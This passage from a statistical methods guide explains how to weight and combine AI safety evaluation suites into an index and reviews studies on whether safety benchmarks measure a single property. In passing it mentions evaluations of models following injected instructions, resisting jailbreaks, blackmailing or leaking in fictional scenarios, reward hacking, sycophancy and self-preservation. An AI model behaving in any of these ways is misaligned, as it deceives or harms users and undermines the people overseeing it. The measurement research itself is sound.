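Fu and Green reanalysed Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiment, using the attitude questions as the anchor, and estimated a loading of 1.653 for the policy questions. The table shows the effect of the full conversation in points on the attitude scale, with standard errors in brackets. The right-hand column adjusts for respondents' views before the canvassers' visit.

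| Method | Without baseline views | With baseline views |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude questions alone | 0.383 (0.214) | 0.418 (0.120) |
| Weighted index, in two steps | 0.384 (0.196) | 0.430 (0.099) |
| Loadings and effect estimated together | 0.384 (0.213) | 0.431 (0.099) |

Without baseline views, the policy questions reduced the standard error only from 0.214 to 0.213. With just two outcome measures, the researchers could estimate the loading only from the conversations' effects, which were too imprecise to determine it well. The two-step figure of 0.196 looks better only because the two-step method treats the estimated loading as exact.

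Baseline views predicted most of the differences between respondents, reducing the unexplained latent variance from 9.16 to 1.32, much as pairing does for training runs. They were also a strong instrument for the loading, which was estimated at 1.549. The policy questions were now worth including, since they lowered the standard error from 0.120 to 0.099, as much as 47% more respondents would have. But the baseline adjustment had a much larger effect. Without it, lowering the standard error from 0.213 to 0.099 would have taken more than four times as many respondents.

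Fu and Green's estimates also imply that the weight on the attitude questions rises from about 0.37 without baseline views to 0.53 with them. The estimates without baseline views were very rough. The error variance of the attitude questions was 3.14, with a standard error of 3.24. Even with 1,578 respondents, the data barely determined the best weights without baseline views.

Fu and Green tested overall fit and found no conflict with a single latent attitude (p-values between 0.923 and 0.980). They also tested whether the questions worked the same way in all three experimental groups, and considered the result (p = 0.171) possible grounds for concern but not decisive evidence.

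The baseline measure has a weakness because it combines four of the eight questions that respondents answered again afterwards. If someone reacts to a question's wording in the same way each time, that reaction enters both the baseline measure and the later error. A developer's baseline suite should therefore have its own prompts and judge.

### Standard errors when the loadings are estimates

In the two-step method, the developer first estimates the loadings and weights, then computes the index and compares the two groups. The usual standard error for this comparison reflects only how much the index varies between runs. If the estimated loading of suite B is too low, the developer divides every B score by too small a number and exaggerates the effect, and this error can't be detected from the variation between runs.

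In the running example, the missing part of the standard error is roughly:

(w_B × τ / λ_B) × (standard error of λ_B)

If the developer estimates the loading from the covariances between suites, with a standard error of 0.4, the component of the index's standard error due to the loading is 0.08. The full standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared components, so it rises only from 0.33 to 0.34. In the paired design, the same uncertainty about the loading would raise it from 0.11 to 0.14, so the correction matters most in experiments that are otherwise most precise. If the loadings come only from effect ratios, the index is no more precise than suite A, and its true standard error is 0.39, regardless of the standard error calculated in the regression.

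The uncertainty comes mainly from the loadings, not the weights. Lau proves that if every rescaled measure has the same true effect, estimating the weights adds nothing to the standard error in large samples. Moving weight between two such measures doesn't change the expected result. With a few dozen runs, however, poorly estimated weights can still make the index noisier than necessary.

The missing part is proportional to τ, so it is zero when the method has no effect. Fedchenko (2026), in *Summary Indices in Treatment Effect Estimation*, shows that for a wide class of indexes, the ordinary test of no effect on any outcome is valid in large samples, but the ordinary confidence interval generally isn't. To test some other set of effects, Fedchenko subtracts the hypothesised effects from the estimated ones before applying the usual test. Both tests require the estimated weights to converge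 as the sample grows, which weights based on effect ratios don't do when the true effect is zero.

Joint estimation corrects the standard error. Fu and Green solve together all the conditions that the data should satisfy, including those that determine the loadings, the error variances and the effect. The standard error of the effect then includes the uncertainty in everything else. They use either maximum likelihood, which assumes normally distributed data, or the generalised method of moments, which doesn't. Another option is the bootstrap, which involves drawing runs at random with replacement, repeating the whole analysis, including the loadings and weights, and measuring how much the effect varies across thousands of repetitions. In the canvassing experiment, without baseline views, the bootstrap and maximum likelihood both gave a standard error of 0.213.

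All these methods are most trustworthy in large samples, and Fu and Green checked the standard errors using simulated samples of 500 subjects. A developer with 40 runs could estimate the loadings and error variances from a larger set of earlier runs, if the suites and their judges have not changed since. The standard error of the new effect would still need to include the uncertainty in those earlier estimates.

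## Weights computed from the correlations between scores, and how they fail

The best weights depend on each suite's loading and error variance, which researchers often haven't estimated. Many instead use a formula that needs only the scores. Lau searched five leading economics journals for articles from 2020 to 2024 that combined several outcomes into an index. An equally weighted average of standardised outcomes appeared in 33 of them, principal component analysis in 30, and inverse-covariance weights in 23. The last two methods derive the weights from how the scores vary together. On safety suites, they can give the most weight to the noisiest suite, or a negative weight to the best one.

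### Two automatic methods

To compute inverse-covariance weights, the developer reverses any score on which lower means safer. They then standardise each suite by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation among the untreated runs. Next they compute the covariance matrix V of the standardised scores and invert it. Each suite's weight is the sum of its row in V⁻¹, divided by the sum of all the entries:

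w = V⁻¹**1** / (**1**′V⁻¹**1**)

These weights give the index the smallest variance of any weights that sum to one. The formula has the same form as the one for correlated errors, except that V is the covariance matrix of the scores themselves, including the part that comes from the latent property. Fedchenko traces the method to a test that O'Brien proposed in 1984 and Anderson adapted for economics in 2008. Anderson reasoned that highly correlated outcomes should count for less because they repeat each other instead of adding new information, as an uncorrelated outcome does.

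Principal component analysis does almost the opposite, choosing the weights that maximize the variance of the index, with the restriction that their squares sum to one. These weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix. The developer can usually find them by starting with equal weights, then repeatedly multiplying them by the matrix and rescaling until they stop changing.

In the running example, the correlation is 0.78 between suites A and B, 0.55 between B and C, and 0.47 between A and C. The table shows the weights each method puts on the standardised scores, with the best possible weights for comparison. The last column gives the error variance after converting each index to suite A's points.

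| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Effect on the index | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-covariance | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| First principal component | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Best weights | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Inverse-covariance weighting gives the largest weight to suite C, which has a reliability of 0.33, and the smallest to suite B, which has a reliability of 0.91. The resulting index is noisier than suite B alone, whose error variance is 0.10. In an experiment with 20 runs per group, the standard error is only slightly larger, 0.36 instead of 0.33, because most of the variation comes from differences in η between runs. In the paired design, it is 0.19 instead of 0.11, so the developer would need nearly three times as many pairs to be equally precise.

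### Choosing weights chooses what is estimated

The effects in the table differ even though the training method and the data are the same. Fedchenko proves that the estimated effect on an index of this kind always equals a weighted sum of the estimated effects on its components. This holds for differences in means, regression, instrumental variables and several other common estimators. The method's effects on A, B and C are 0.41, 0.48 and 0.29 standard deviations. Its effect on the inverse-covariance index is therefore 0.36 × 0.41 + 0.20 × 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.29, or 0.37.

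The effect on the principal component is 0.69, which is larger than the effect on any suite. This is because the component's weights are scaled so that their squares sum to one, which makes the weights sum to 1.73. A reader who took 0.69 for a typical improvement would greatly overestimate it. If two reports used different weights, their results might differ because of the weights rather than the models.

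The result holds only if every run uses the same weights. If some runs lack a score on one suite, spreading its weight over the remaining suites makes the index measure something slightly different in those runs, and the effect on the index is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the effects on the suites. Fedchenko recommends estimating the effect on each component separately, with explicit assumptions about the missing data, and then combining the estimates with fixed weights.

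### Why the noisiest suite gets the most weight

O'Brien's theorem concerns several estimates of the same number, so inverse-covariance weighting is right if the intervention has the same effect on every standardised score. If the suites measure one latent property, the effects usually differ, because each is proportional to the suite's standardised loading, l. When ψ is 1, l is the suite's loading divided by the standard deviation of its scores. It equals the square root of the suite's reliability, so it is 0.82 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.58 for C.

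Minimising the variance of the scores treats real differences in safety as if they were noise. When the weights sum to one, the easiest way to get a small variance is to favour suites that respond weakly to η. The inverse-covariance index rises by only 0.74 when η rises by one unit, so the weighting has removed part of what the developer wanted to measure.

Improving the best suite can even make the index worse. Suppose suite B's makers eliminate all its noise, so that it measures η perfectly. B then correlates more strongly with A and C, its inverse-covariance weight falls from 0.20 to 0.13, and the index's error variance rises from 0.33 to 0.37.

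The remedy is to replace the vector of ones with the vector of standardised loadings:

w = V⁻¹**l** / (**l**′V⁻¹**l**)

These weights minimise the variance of the index while keeping its response to η at one. This constraint fixes the part of the variance that comes from η, so minimising the total variance minimises the noise. In the running example, the formula gives the weights in the last row of the table, which are the earlier best weights expressed for standardised scores. The developer could also divide each score by its loading instead of its standard deviation and keep the vector of ones. Both approaches require estimates of the loadings, which the automatic methods seemed to make unnecessary.

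Anderson's reasoning works well in one case. Suppose three suites each have a reliability of 0.67, and two of them share a judge, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.6. The best weights are the inverse-covariance weights, which are 0.28 for each of those two and 0.44 for the independent suite. Principal component analysis instead gives each of the two suites that share a judge slightly more weight than the independent one.

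Two suites can be highly correlated because they share errors or because both measure the property well, and their correlation does not reveal which. Inverse-covariance weighting suits the first case, and principal component analysis does better in the second. If the errors are independent and all suites are equally reliable, inverse-covariance weighting gives equal weights.

### When a good suite gets a negative weight

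Fedchenko derives the condition for a negative weight when all the outcomes reflect one latent factor and their errors are independent. The covariance matrix then consists of a diagonal matrix of error variances plus the product of the loading vector with itself, and a standard formula gives the inverse. For standardised scores with ψ = 1, each suite's weight is proportional to:

(1 − κl) / (1 − l²)

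The number κ is the same for every suite:

κ = [sum of l/(1 − l²)] / [1 + sum of l²/(1 − l²)]

The denominator 1 − l² is always positive, so a weight is negative exactly when l is greater than 1/κ. In the running example, κ is 1.022, so the threshold is 0.978. Suite B's l is 0.953, just below it.

Suppose the developer adds two more suites as noisy as C, with independent errors. The threshold falls to 0.933 and B's weight becomes −0.13. A gets 0.20 and each of the three noisy suites gets 0.31. Although both new suites are valid, the index's error variance rises from 0.33 to 0.62. With the best weights, it would have fallen from 0.08 to 0.074.

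Correlated errors could also produce a negative weight in the earlier calculation, where it went to the noisy suite C and made the index more precise. Here it goes to the most reliable suite and makes the index less precise.

A very effective training method can have the same result. Anderson's procedure computes covariances from treated and untreated runs together, so the difference between the groups adds to the variance that the suites share. With the original three suites and τ = 0.5, this lowers B's weight from 0.20 to 0.17. If τ were above about 1.4, B's weight would be negative.

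With negative weights, an index can fall even when the score on every suite rises. Suppose a method raises the score on B by one standard deviation and the scores on the other four suites by 0.05 standard deviations each. The index of five suites then falls by about 0.07. This can't happen if the method affects the scores only through a single latent property, because in that model the sum of the weights times the standardised loadings is always positive. But the model can be wrong, for example because the method changes how B's judge scores the answers, and developers can rarely rule that out.

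According to Lau, the weights are guaranteed to be positive if all the scores have the same standard deviation and the absolute values of each suite's correlations with the others add up to less than 0.5. Suites that measure the same property will seldom meet this condition. A weight can still be positive when the condition isn't met, as with B in the running example, whose correlations add up to 1.33. Developers should therefore compute the weights and check whether any are negative.

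Negative weights also occur in published research. Fedchenko recalculated the weights in three economics studies:

- Allcott and colleagues studied people who deactivated Facebook. In their index of well-being, self-reported happiness had a weight of −0.15.
- Carranza and colleagues studied skill certificates for young job seekers in Johannesburg. In their labour market index, having a job had a weight of −1.04 and weekly earnings a weight of −3.30, while hours worked had 2.36 and hourly wages 2.93.
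- Baranov and colleagues studied therapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. One measure of general functioning had a weight of −0.09 in their index of depression after one year.

These figures were calculated after the researchers standardised the finished index. Without that step, the weight on weekly earnings would be −2.58. The weights are probably so extreme because weekly earnings are roughly hours worked times the hourly wage, so the components nearly duplicate each other. With the weights after standardisation, a programme that raised weekly earnings by 0.1 standard deviations and changed nothing else would lower the labour market index by 0.33.

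A component's weight also depends on which other components are in the index. In the therapy study, the standard formula gave a depression score from the six-month survey a positive weight in that survey's index, but a weight of −0.02 in an index covering three surveys. Fedchenko advises researchers to report the weights and not to use an index with a negative weight.

### The arbitrary sign of a principal component

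If scores on all the suites are positively correlated, their weights in the first principal component all have the same sign. If some are negatively correlated, the signs can differ. This could happen in a safety index that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, if models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. A method that improved both behaviours might then have little effect on the index, because the two gains would offset each other.

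The sign of the whole component is also arbitrary, since reversing every weight leaves the variance unchanged, so software sets it by a rule. Lau reports that Stata makes the sum of the weights positive, Matlab makes the largest weight positive, and a standard function in R makes the first variable's weight positive or zero. The right choice is obvious when all the weights have the same sign, but otherwise the software's rule can determine whether an intervention appears to help or harm.

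Lau found this problem in an experiment by Karlan and colleagues on cash transfers in Ghana during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of 1,508 households, about half received eight payments and the rest received one. The researchers combined six measures of social distancing into a principal component and found a positive effect, significant at the 1% level. When Lau repeated the analysis in R, the sign of the effect depended on which measure came first in the list, and the effect was significant at the 1% level either way.

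The positive estimate was doubtful. None of the effects on the six measures was significant at the 1% level, and the effect on the index was larger than any of them. Two measures had negative weights. Mask wearing had the most negative estimated effect and the most negative weight, so the apparent decline in mask wearing raised the index. With inverse-covariance weights or a plain average, the effect was smaller and not significant even at the 10% level.

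Ordinary standard errors can also fail when the weight that determines the sign is close to zero, because small changes in the data can then reverse the whole index. In Lau's simulations with 25 outcomes, the estimates in this situation formed two separate clusters, which a conventional confidence interval does not allow for.

### Whether these indexes detect effects more often

Researchers often justify an index by its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Fedchenko calculated the power of equal weights, inverse-covariance weights and separate tests of each outcome in eight comparisons from the same three studies. The separate tests used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The calculations treated the estimated effects as the true ones, after scaling down those from the therapy study. Equal weights had the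 highest power in four comparisons and separate tests in the other four, so inverse-covariance weights never had the highest. For one index of political polarisation, the power was 0.95 with separate tests, 0.93 with inverse-covariance weights and 0.70 with equal weights. For an index of depression over time, the figures in the same order were 0.39, 0.51 and 0.58.

No ranking of these methods by power holds in general, because power depends on the pattern of the effects. Separate tests easily detect a large change in one outcome, while an index is better suited to detecting small changes in many outcomes. Lau shows that the weights that maximise the t-statistic are proportional to V⁻¹ times the vector of true effects. A developer doesn't know those effects in advance, but under the model with a single latent property, they must be proportional to the loadings.

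Fu and Green's simulation is an example of this case. The best weights had the most power, followed by principal component analysis, inverse-covariance weights and then a plain average. All three measures had a loading of 1, and their noise settings of 0.5, 0.1 and 2, if read as variances, match the error variances of suites A, B and C in suite A's points. The latent effect ranged from 0 to 0.45. In the running example, however, a plain average of the scores in suite A's points does slightly better than inverse-covariance weights, with an error variance of 0.29 compared with 0.33.

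These results seem to conflict with a theorem by Fedchenko, which gives conditions under which inverse-covariance weights have the most power of any weights. The conditions are that the experiment is randomised, the effect is small, the variances are equal in both groups, the estimate is based on the difference in means, and the effect, measured in standard deviations, is the same on every outcome. Lau shows that these weights maximise the t-statistic only if the last condition holds.

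Fu and Green's simulation violates that condition. Its three measures have equal effects in raw points, but the noisier ones have larger standard deviations, so standardising shrinks their effects more. Dividing by the standard deviations made the method inefficient in this simulation. With raw scores, the inverse-covariance formula would have produced the optimal weights, because the raw effects were equal and the errors independent.

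### Testing a specific set of effects

For an inverse-covariance index, Fedchenko's test of a specific set of effects, the shifted t-test, uses this statistic:

t = (estimated index effect − effect implied by the hypothesis) / standard error

Suppose an earlier report found raw effects of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.25 on suites A, B and C. With the new experiment's weights and standard deviations, these imply an index effect of 0.37. If the new estimate is 0.10 with a conventional standard error of 0.27, the t-statistic for the difference is −1.0, so the new estimate is consistent with the earlier effects.

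The test's hypothesis concerns the three effects together. The test is not generally valid for the broader claim that the index effect is 0.37, because many other sets of effects also imply that value. For the same reason, the hypotheses that the test does not reject give a range of possible sets of effects, not a confidence interval for the index effect.

### Nonnegative weights chosen by worst-case error

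Lau extends the nonnegative weights described earlier to allow for the possibility that some outcomes are misleading. The bias of an outcome is the difference between the true effect on it and the effect on the latent property. The researcher sets a limit B on the overall size of the biases and chooses the weights that minimise the worst possible mean squared error:

variance of the estimate + largest possible squared bias

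If the square root of the sum of the squared biases is at most B, the largest possible squared bias of the index is B² times the sum of the squared weights. This penalises an index that relies heavily on one outcome. When B = 0, the weights are the same as the earlier ones, and as B grows, they approach equality.

Lau applies the method to standardised outcomes. For safety suites, dividing the scores by their loadings first makes more sense, because differences in reliability would otherwise count as bias. In the running example with 20 runs per group, if the developer sets B at 0.2 of suite A's points, the weights become 0.31 for suite A, 0.57 for suite B and 0.12 for suite C, compared with 0.16, 0.80 and 0.04 when there is no bias. The square root of the worst-case error falls only from 0.37 to 0.36, and in the paired design from 0.20 to 0.18.

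The developer has to choose B by judgement because the biases can't be learned from the data. Lau also offers an adaptive version for researchers who can give only a range for B. For each B in the range, this version divides the worst-case error of a set of weights by the lowest worst-case error achievable at that B. It then chooses the weights whose largest ratio is smallest. Both versions widen the usual confidence interval to allow for bias.

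In the Ghana experiment, both versions gave a positive effect that was not significant at the 10% level. Lau then accounted for two measures that were probably less informative. People wear masks when they meet others, so mask wearing may be a poor measure of distancing, and a household cannot fully control how often visitors come. The effect became significant at the 5% level only when Lau allowed for large biases and assumed that the other four measures were much less biased than these two. Under the adaptive version, the confidence interval still included zero.

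## Do safety evaluations measure one property?

All the weighting methods described so far, including Lau's allowance for misleading outcomes, assume that one latent property underlies the suites. If there are two, an index has no single effect to estimate, and the weights determine which property it reflects. Several research groups have tested this assumption by running many models through many suites. It fails for safety as a whole but holds better for narrower properties, such as refusing harmful requests.

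### What one property predicts

Suppose all the suites depend on one property and their errors are independent. The correlation between two suites is then the product of their standardised loadings. For suites A and B in the running example, that is 0.82 × 0.95, or 0.78. If a higher score means a safer model on every suite, all the correlations should be positive. They should also fit together. For any four suites:

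r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

Each product contains each of the four loadings once. Three suites don't allow this check, because a developer can usually find three loadings that reproduce three positive correlations exactly.

Two suites that measure the same property can still correlate weakly if their scores are noisy. For example, two suites like C, each with a reliability of 0.33, would correlate at only 0.33. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for the noise, and here it gives 1.

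Factor analysis applies the same reasoning to many suites at once. The analyst starts from the table of correlations and looks for loadings whose products reproduce it as closely as possible. If one factor does not reproduce the table well enough, the analyst adds a second, and each suite then has a loading on both. A factor's share of the variance is the average of its squared loadings. This share can be well below 100% even when one property accounts for all the correlations. In the running example, the factor explains 64% of the variance, and the rest is noise.

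A better guide is how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones. Two common measures of this are RMSEA, which should be below about 0.06, and CFI, which should be above about 0.95. Parallel analysis, another check, keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the factor of the same rank in random data of the same size.

Capability tests come fairly close to measuring one property. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) studied 156 models on ten capability benchmarks, and parallel analysis supported a single factor. That factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

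### Eight safety benchmarks and at least two factors

Safety benchmarks seem to measure more than one property. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly (RMSEA 0.32). The fit improved with two factors, which explained 69% (CFI 0.88), and again with three, which explained 77% (CFI 0.97).

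They chose three factors, but the number is uncertain. RMSEA did not show a close fit with any number of factors. Parallel analysis gave three factors in one version and two in another. When they fitted a model directly to the 5,055 individual test items, one criterion supported two dimensions, but predictions for new AI models kept improving slightly up to four. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

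| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and the abilities they measure correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. Independent noise can weaken a positive correlation but can't make it strongly negative, so the negative correlations are better evidence against a single safety property than the 47% is.

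The names of the factors are less certain than the split between them. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer also test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. The scoring methods in the last column of the table may explain why. All four benchmarks with language-model judges are in one group, and both benchmarks with string matching are in another. The contextual harm factor could partly reflect string matching, and eight benchmarks are too few to separate the two explanations.

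Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn against a plain average of such scores. A plain average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure, and it hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A developer could raise the average by making a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

### Same concept or same scoring method?

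In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether two tests agree because they measure the same concept or because they use the same method. In their multitrait-multimethod design, the researcher measures every concept with every method and compares the correlations. Tests of the same concept should agree strongly (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity).

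Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and 53 models. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four whose results depended on output formatting, which left 48. They gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label and compared the model rankings each benchmark produced. Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently produced similar rankings. Among benchmarks that shared a refusal, safety detection or bias label, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

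They also predicted models' answers to individual questions from either one trait shared by two benchmarks or a separate trait for each. For benchmarks with the same label, separate traits raised the accuracy measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.012 for capability and 0.032 for safety. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark. The shared-trait model couldn't represent an inverse relationship, so that gain doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed negative loadings and found the two kinds of benchmark at opposite ends of one factor.

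Desai and colleagues then asked what predicts agreement between benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a scoring format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between language-model judges and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and that for concept fell to −0.058. The second comparison may exaggerate the role of format, because most of the judge-scored benchmarks in this group probably test refusal, which makes format and concept hard to separate. But model rankings on a multiple-choice refusal benchmark were closer to those on other multiple-choice tests than to those on the judge-scored refusal benchmarks, which suggests that format does have an effect.

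Bias benchmarks have the same problem. Desai and colleagues found that a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed more than two gender tests from different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, the two gender tests should agree more.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effects of prompts and scoring by running every set of prompts from five benchmarks with every scorer on 13 open models. All five scorers judged the same stored responses, so differences between scorers could not come from chance in the models' answers. For a typical model, the unsafe rate had a standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across sets of prompts. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive.

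At the extremes, however, the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer gave an average unsafe rate of 97%, while JailbreakBench's scorer gave about 12% for the same responses. A scorer that labels nearly everything unsafe can't distinguish between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their comparison of rankings. With the remaining scorers, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

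They also compared ten categories of harm and found only four in which different benchmarks' results for the same harm agreed more closely than one benchmark's results for different harms. Agreement between benchmarks was closer for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content than for privacy, political campaigning and hate, where context matters more. An index that combines refusal suites may therefore be sound for fraud but doubtful for privacy.

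### Evidence for a general factor

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found more support for a single property. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained a substantial share of the variance. They compare this factor to the general factor in tests of human intelligence. The main exception was self-preservation, on which models that did well overall tended to do worse.

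The pattern has other possible explanations. A single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every scenario, so its errors could make the scores correlate even if the behaviours don't. On 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters, but the judge and the raters seldom chose the same criteria to explain a failure (agreement of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The study also covered more behaviours than models, which makes the factor analysis less stable.

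*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) gives some support from a more varied set of alignment evaluations. Two evaluations with the same aim, such as detecting sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), often had strongly correlated scores. However, scores on two evaluations of reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task, were not strongly correlated. Two suites may therefore measure different properties even when they share a narrow label.

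### Safety evaluations for agents

The evidence for a common property is weaker still for agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 for four random rankings, so the benchmarks agreed no more than chance would predict.

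Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four agent benchmarks, three of which had broad coverage:

- R-Judge asks a model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks at a user's request.

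The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22 among the 18 models with scores on all three. A parallel analysis of the three safety scores and two capability tests retained no factors. Wang and colleagues consider 18 models too few to draw conclusions about latent factors either way, so the audit neither supports nor rules out a common safety factor. Noise from the choice of test items is unlikely to explain the low correlations, because the reliability of each score, estimated from random halves of its items, was at least 0.96.

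Llama-3.1-8B shows how far the rankings can differ. It had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless and had the second-worst score on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Anyone building an index would have to decide whether to treat such incompetence as safety or noise, whatever weights they used.

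### Confounding with general capability

Two suites can also agree because both depend on how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first large study of this problem. They computed a capability score for each model from the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, and then correlated it with safety scores. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability or the computing power used in training. For chat models, the correlations included:

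| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

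A higher score means a safer model in every row, so more capable models did better on the first two benchmarks and worse on the others. An index that gave every benchmark a positive weight would mix scores that rise with capability and scores that fall with it. Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

Later studies partly confirmed this. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using any labels, the analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Six suites of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value. WMDP correlated with reasoning at −0.89, and BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated with it at 0.85. BBQ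 had almost no correlation with the safety dimension. Desai and colleagues likewise found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Some BBQ questions require a model to recognise that a passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that reasons poorly can appear prejudiced.

These correlations with capability can change as more models are tested, though. Wang and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation between this and capability was −0.44 among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, but −0.16 in an expanded set of 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 among the original 21 models to 0.34 in an expanded set of 41. Both changes could be due to chance, but they make the 2024 figures a poor guide to current models.

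A developer can check for this confounding with a partial correlation, which compares two suites among models of equal capability:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √[(1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²)]

Here r₁c and r₂c are the suites' correlations with capability. If two suites correlate at 0.60 with each other and each correlates at 0.72 with capability, their partial correlation is only 0.17, so most of their agreement comes from capability.

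This adjustment can remove too much. If capable models are safer because they understand more requests correctly, capability is part of the reason for their safety, not just a source of error. Runs that start from the same base model also differ much less in capability, so the problem is smaller in an experiment that uses only such runs. But correlations from a leaderboard of very different models are then weak evidence of how the suites behave in that experiment.

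### How much the disagreement proves

Safety tests can be good even if their results are weakly correlated. Desai and colleagues compare safety concepts to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs that need not be correlated. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, similarly argue that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm, so it makes little sense to validate one by its agreement with another. This is a good defence of the suites, but it is incompatible with the assumption behind the optimal weights, that whatever a suite doesn't share with the others is noise. If a suite on privacy measures something that no other suite covers, the formula will give it a small weight for that reason, so the weights for a concept with many distinct parts need to be chosen in another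 way.

Results also depend on which models are in the cohort. If the latent spread in the running example fell from 1 to 0.25, the correlation between A and B would drop from 0.78 to 0.49 and the share of variance explained from 64% to 39%, even though the evaluations would still measure only one property. Correlations also vary more by chance in small cohorts. Wang and colleagues first saw a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm among seven models and took it for a trade-off. Among 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

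The number of dimensions a study finds depends just as much on which suites it includes. Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks and many jailbreak suites, and found one dimension for each group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks but added tests of truthfulness and over-refusal, and found divisions within safety. Ai2 says that other benchmarks could reveal other dimensions, and its models all date from March 2025 or earlier. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows how many safety properties there are.

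Evaluations of a narrower property are more likely to measure one thing. Besides the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test among 19 models, after adjusting for capability. Only AgentHarm gives models tools, so similar prompts don't fully explain the correlation. However, both tests used judges from OpenAI, and resampling developers gives a wide interval for the correlation, from 0.17 to 0.97. Compliance with harmful requests is probably the best candidate for a single property, but developers should still check whether this holds for the suites and models they use.

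### What an index of refusal and over-refusal hides

Two properties are enough to describe the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Strictness, s, is a model's tendency to refuse requests of any kind. Discernment, d, is its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the simplest case, without noise:

share of harmful requests refused = constant + d + s

share of harmless requests answered = constant + d − s

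The average of the two depends only on d, because s cancels. These three invented models have the same index:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| R | 45% | 95% | 70% |

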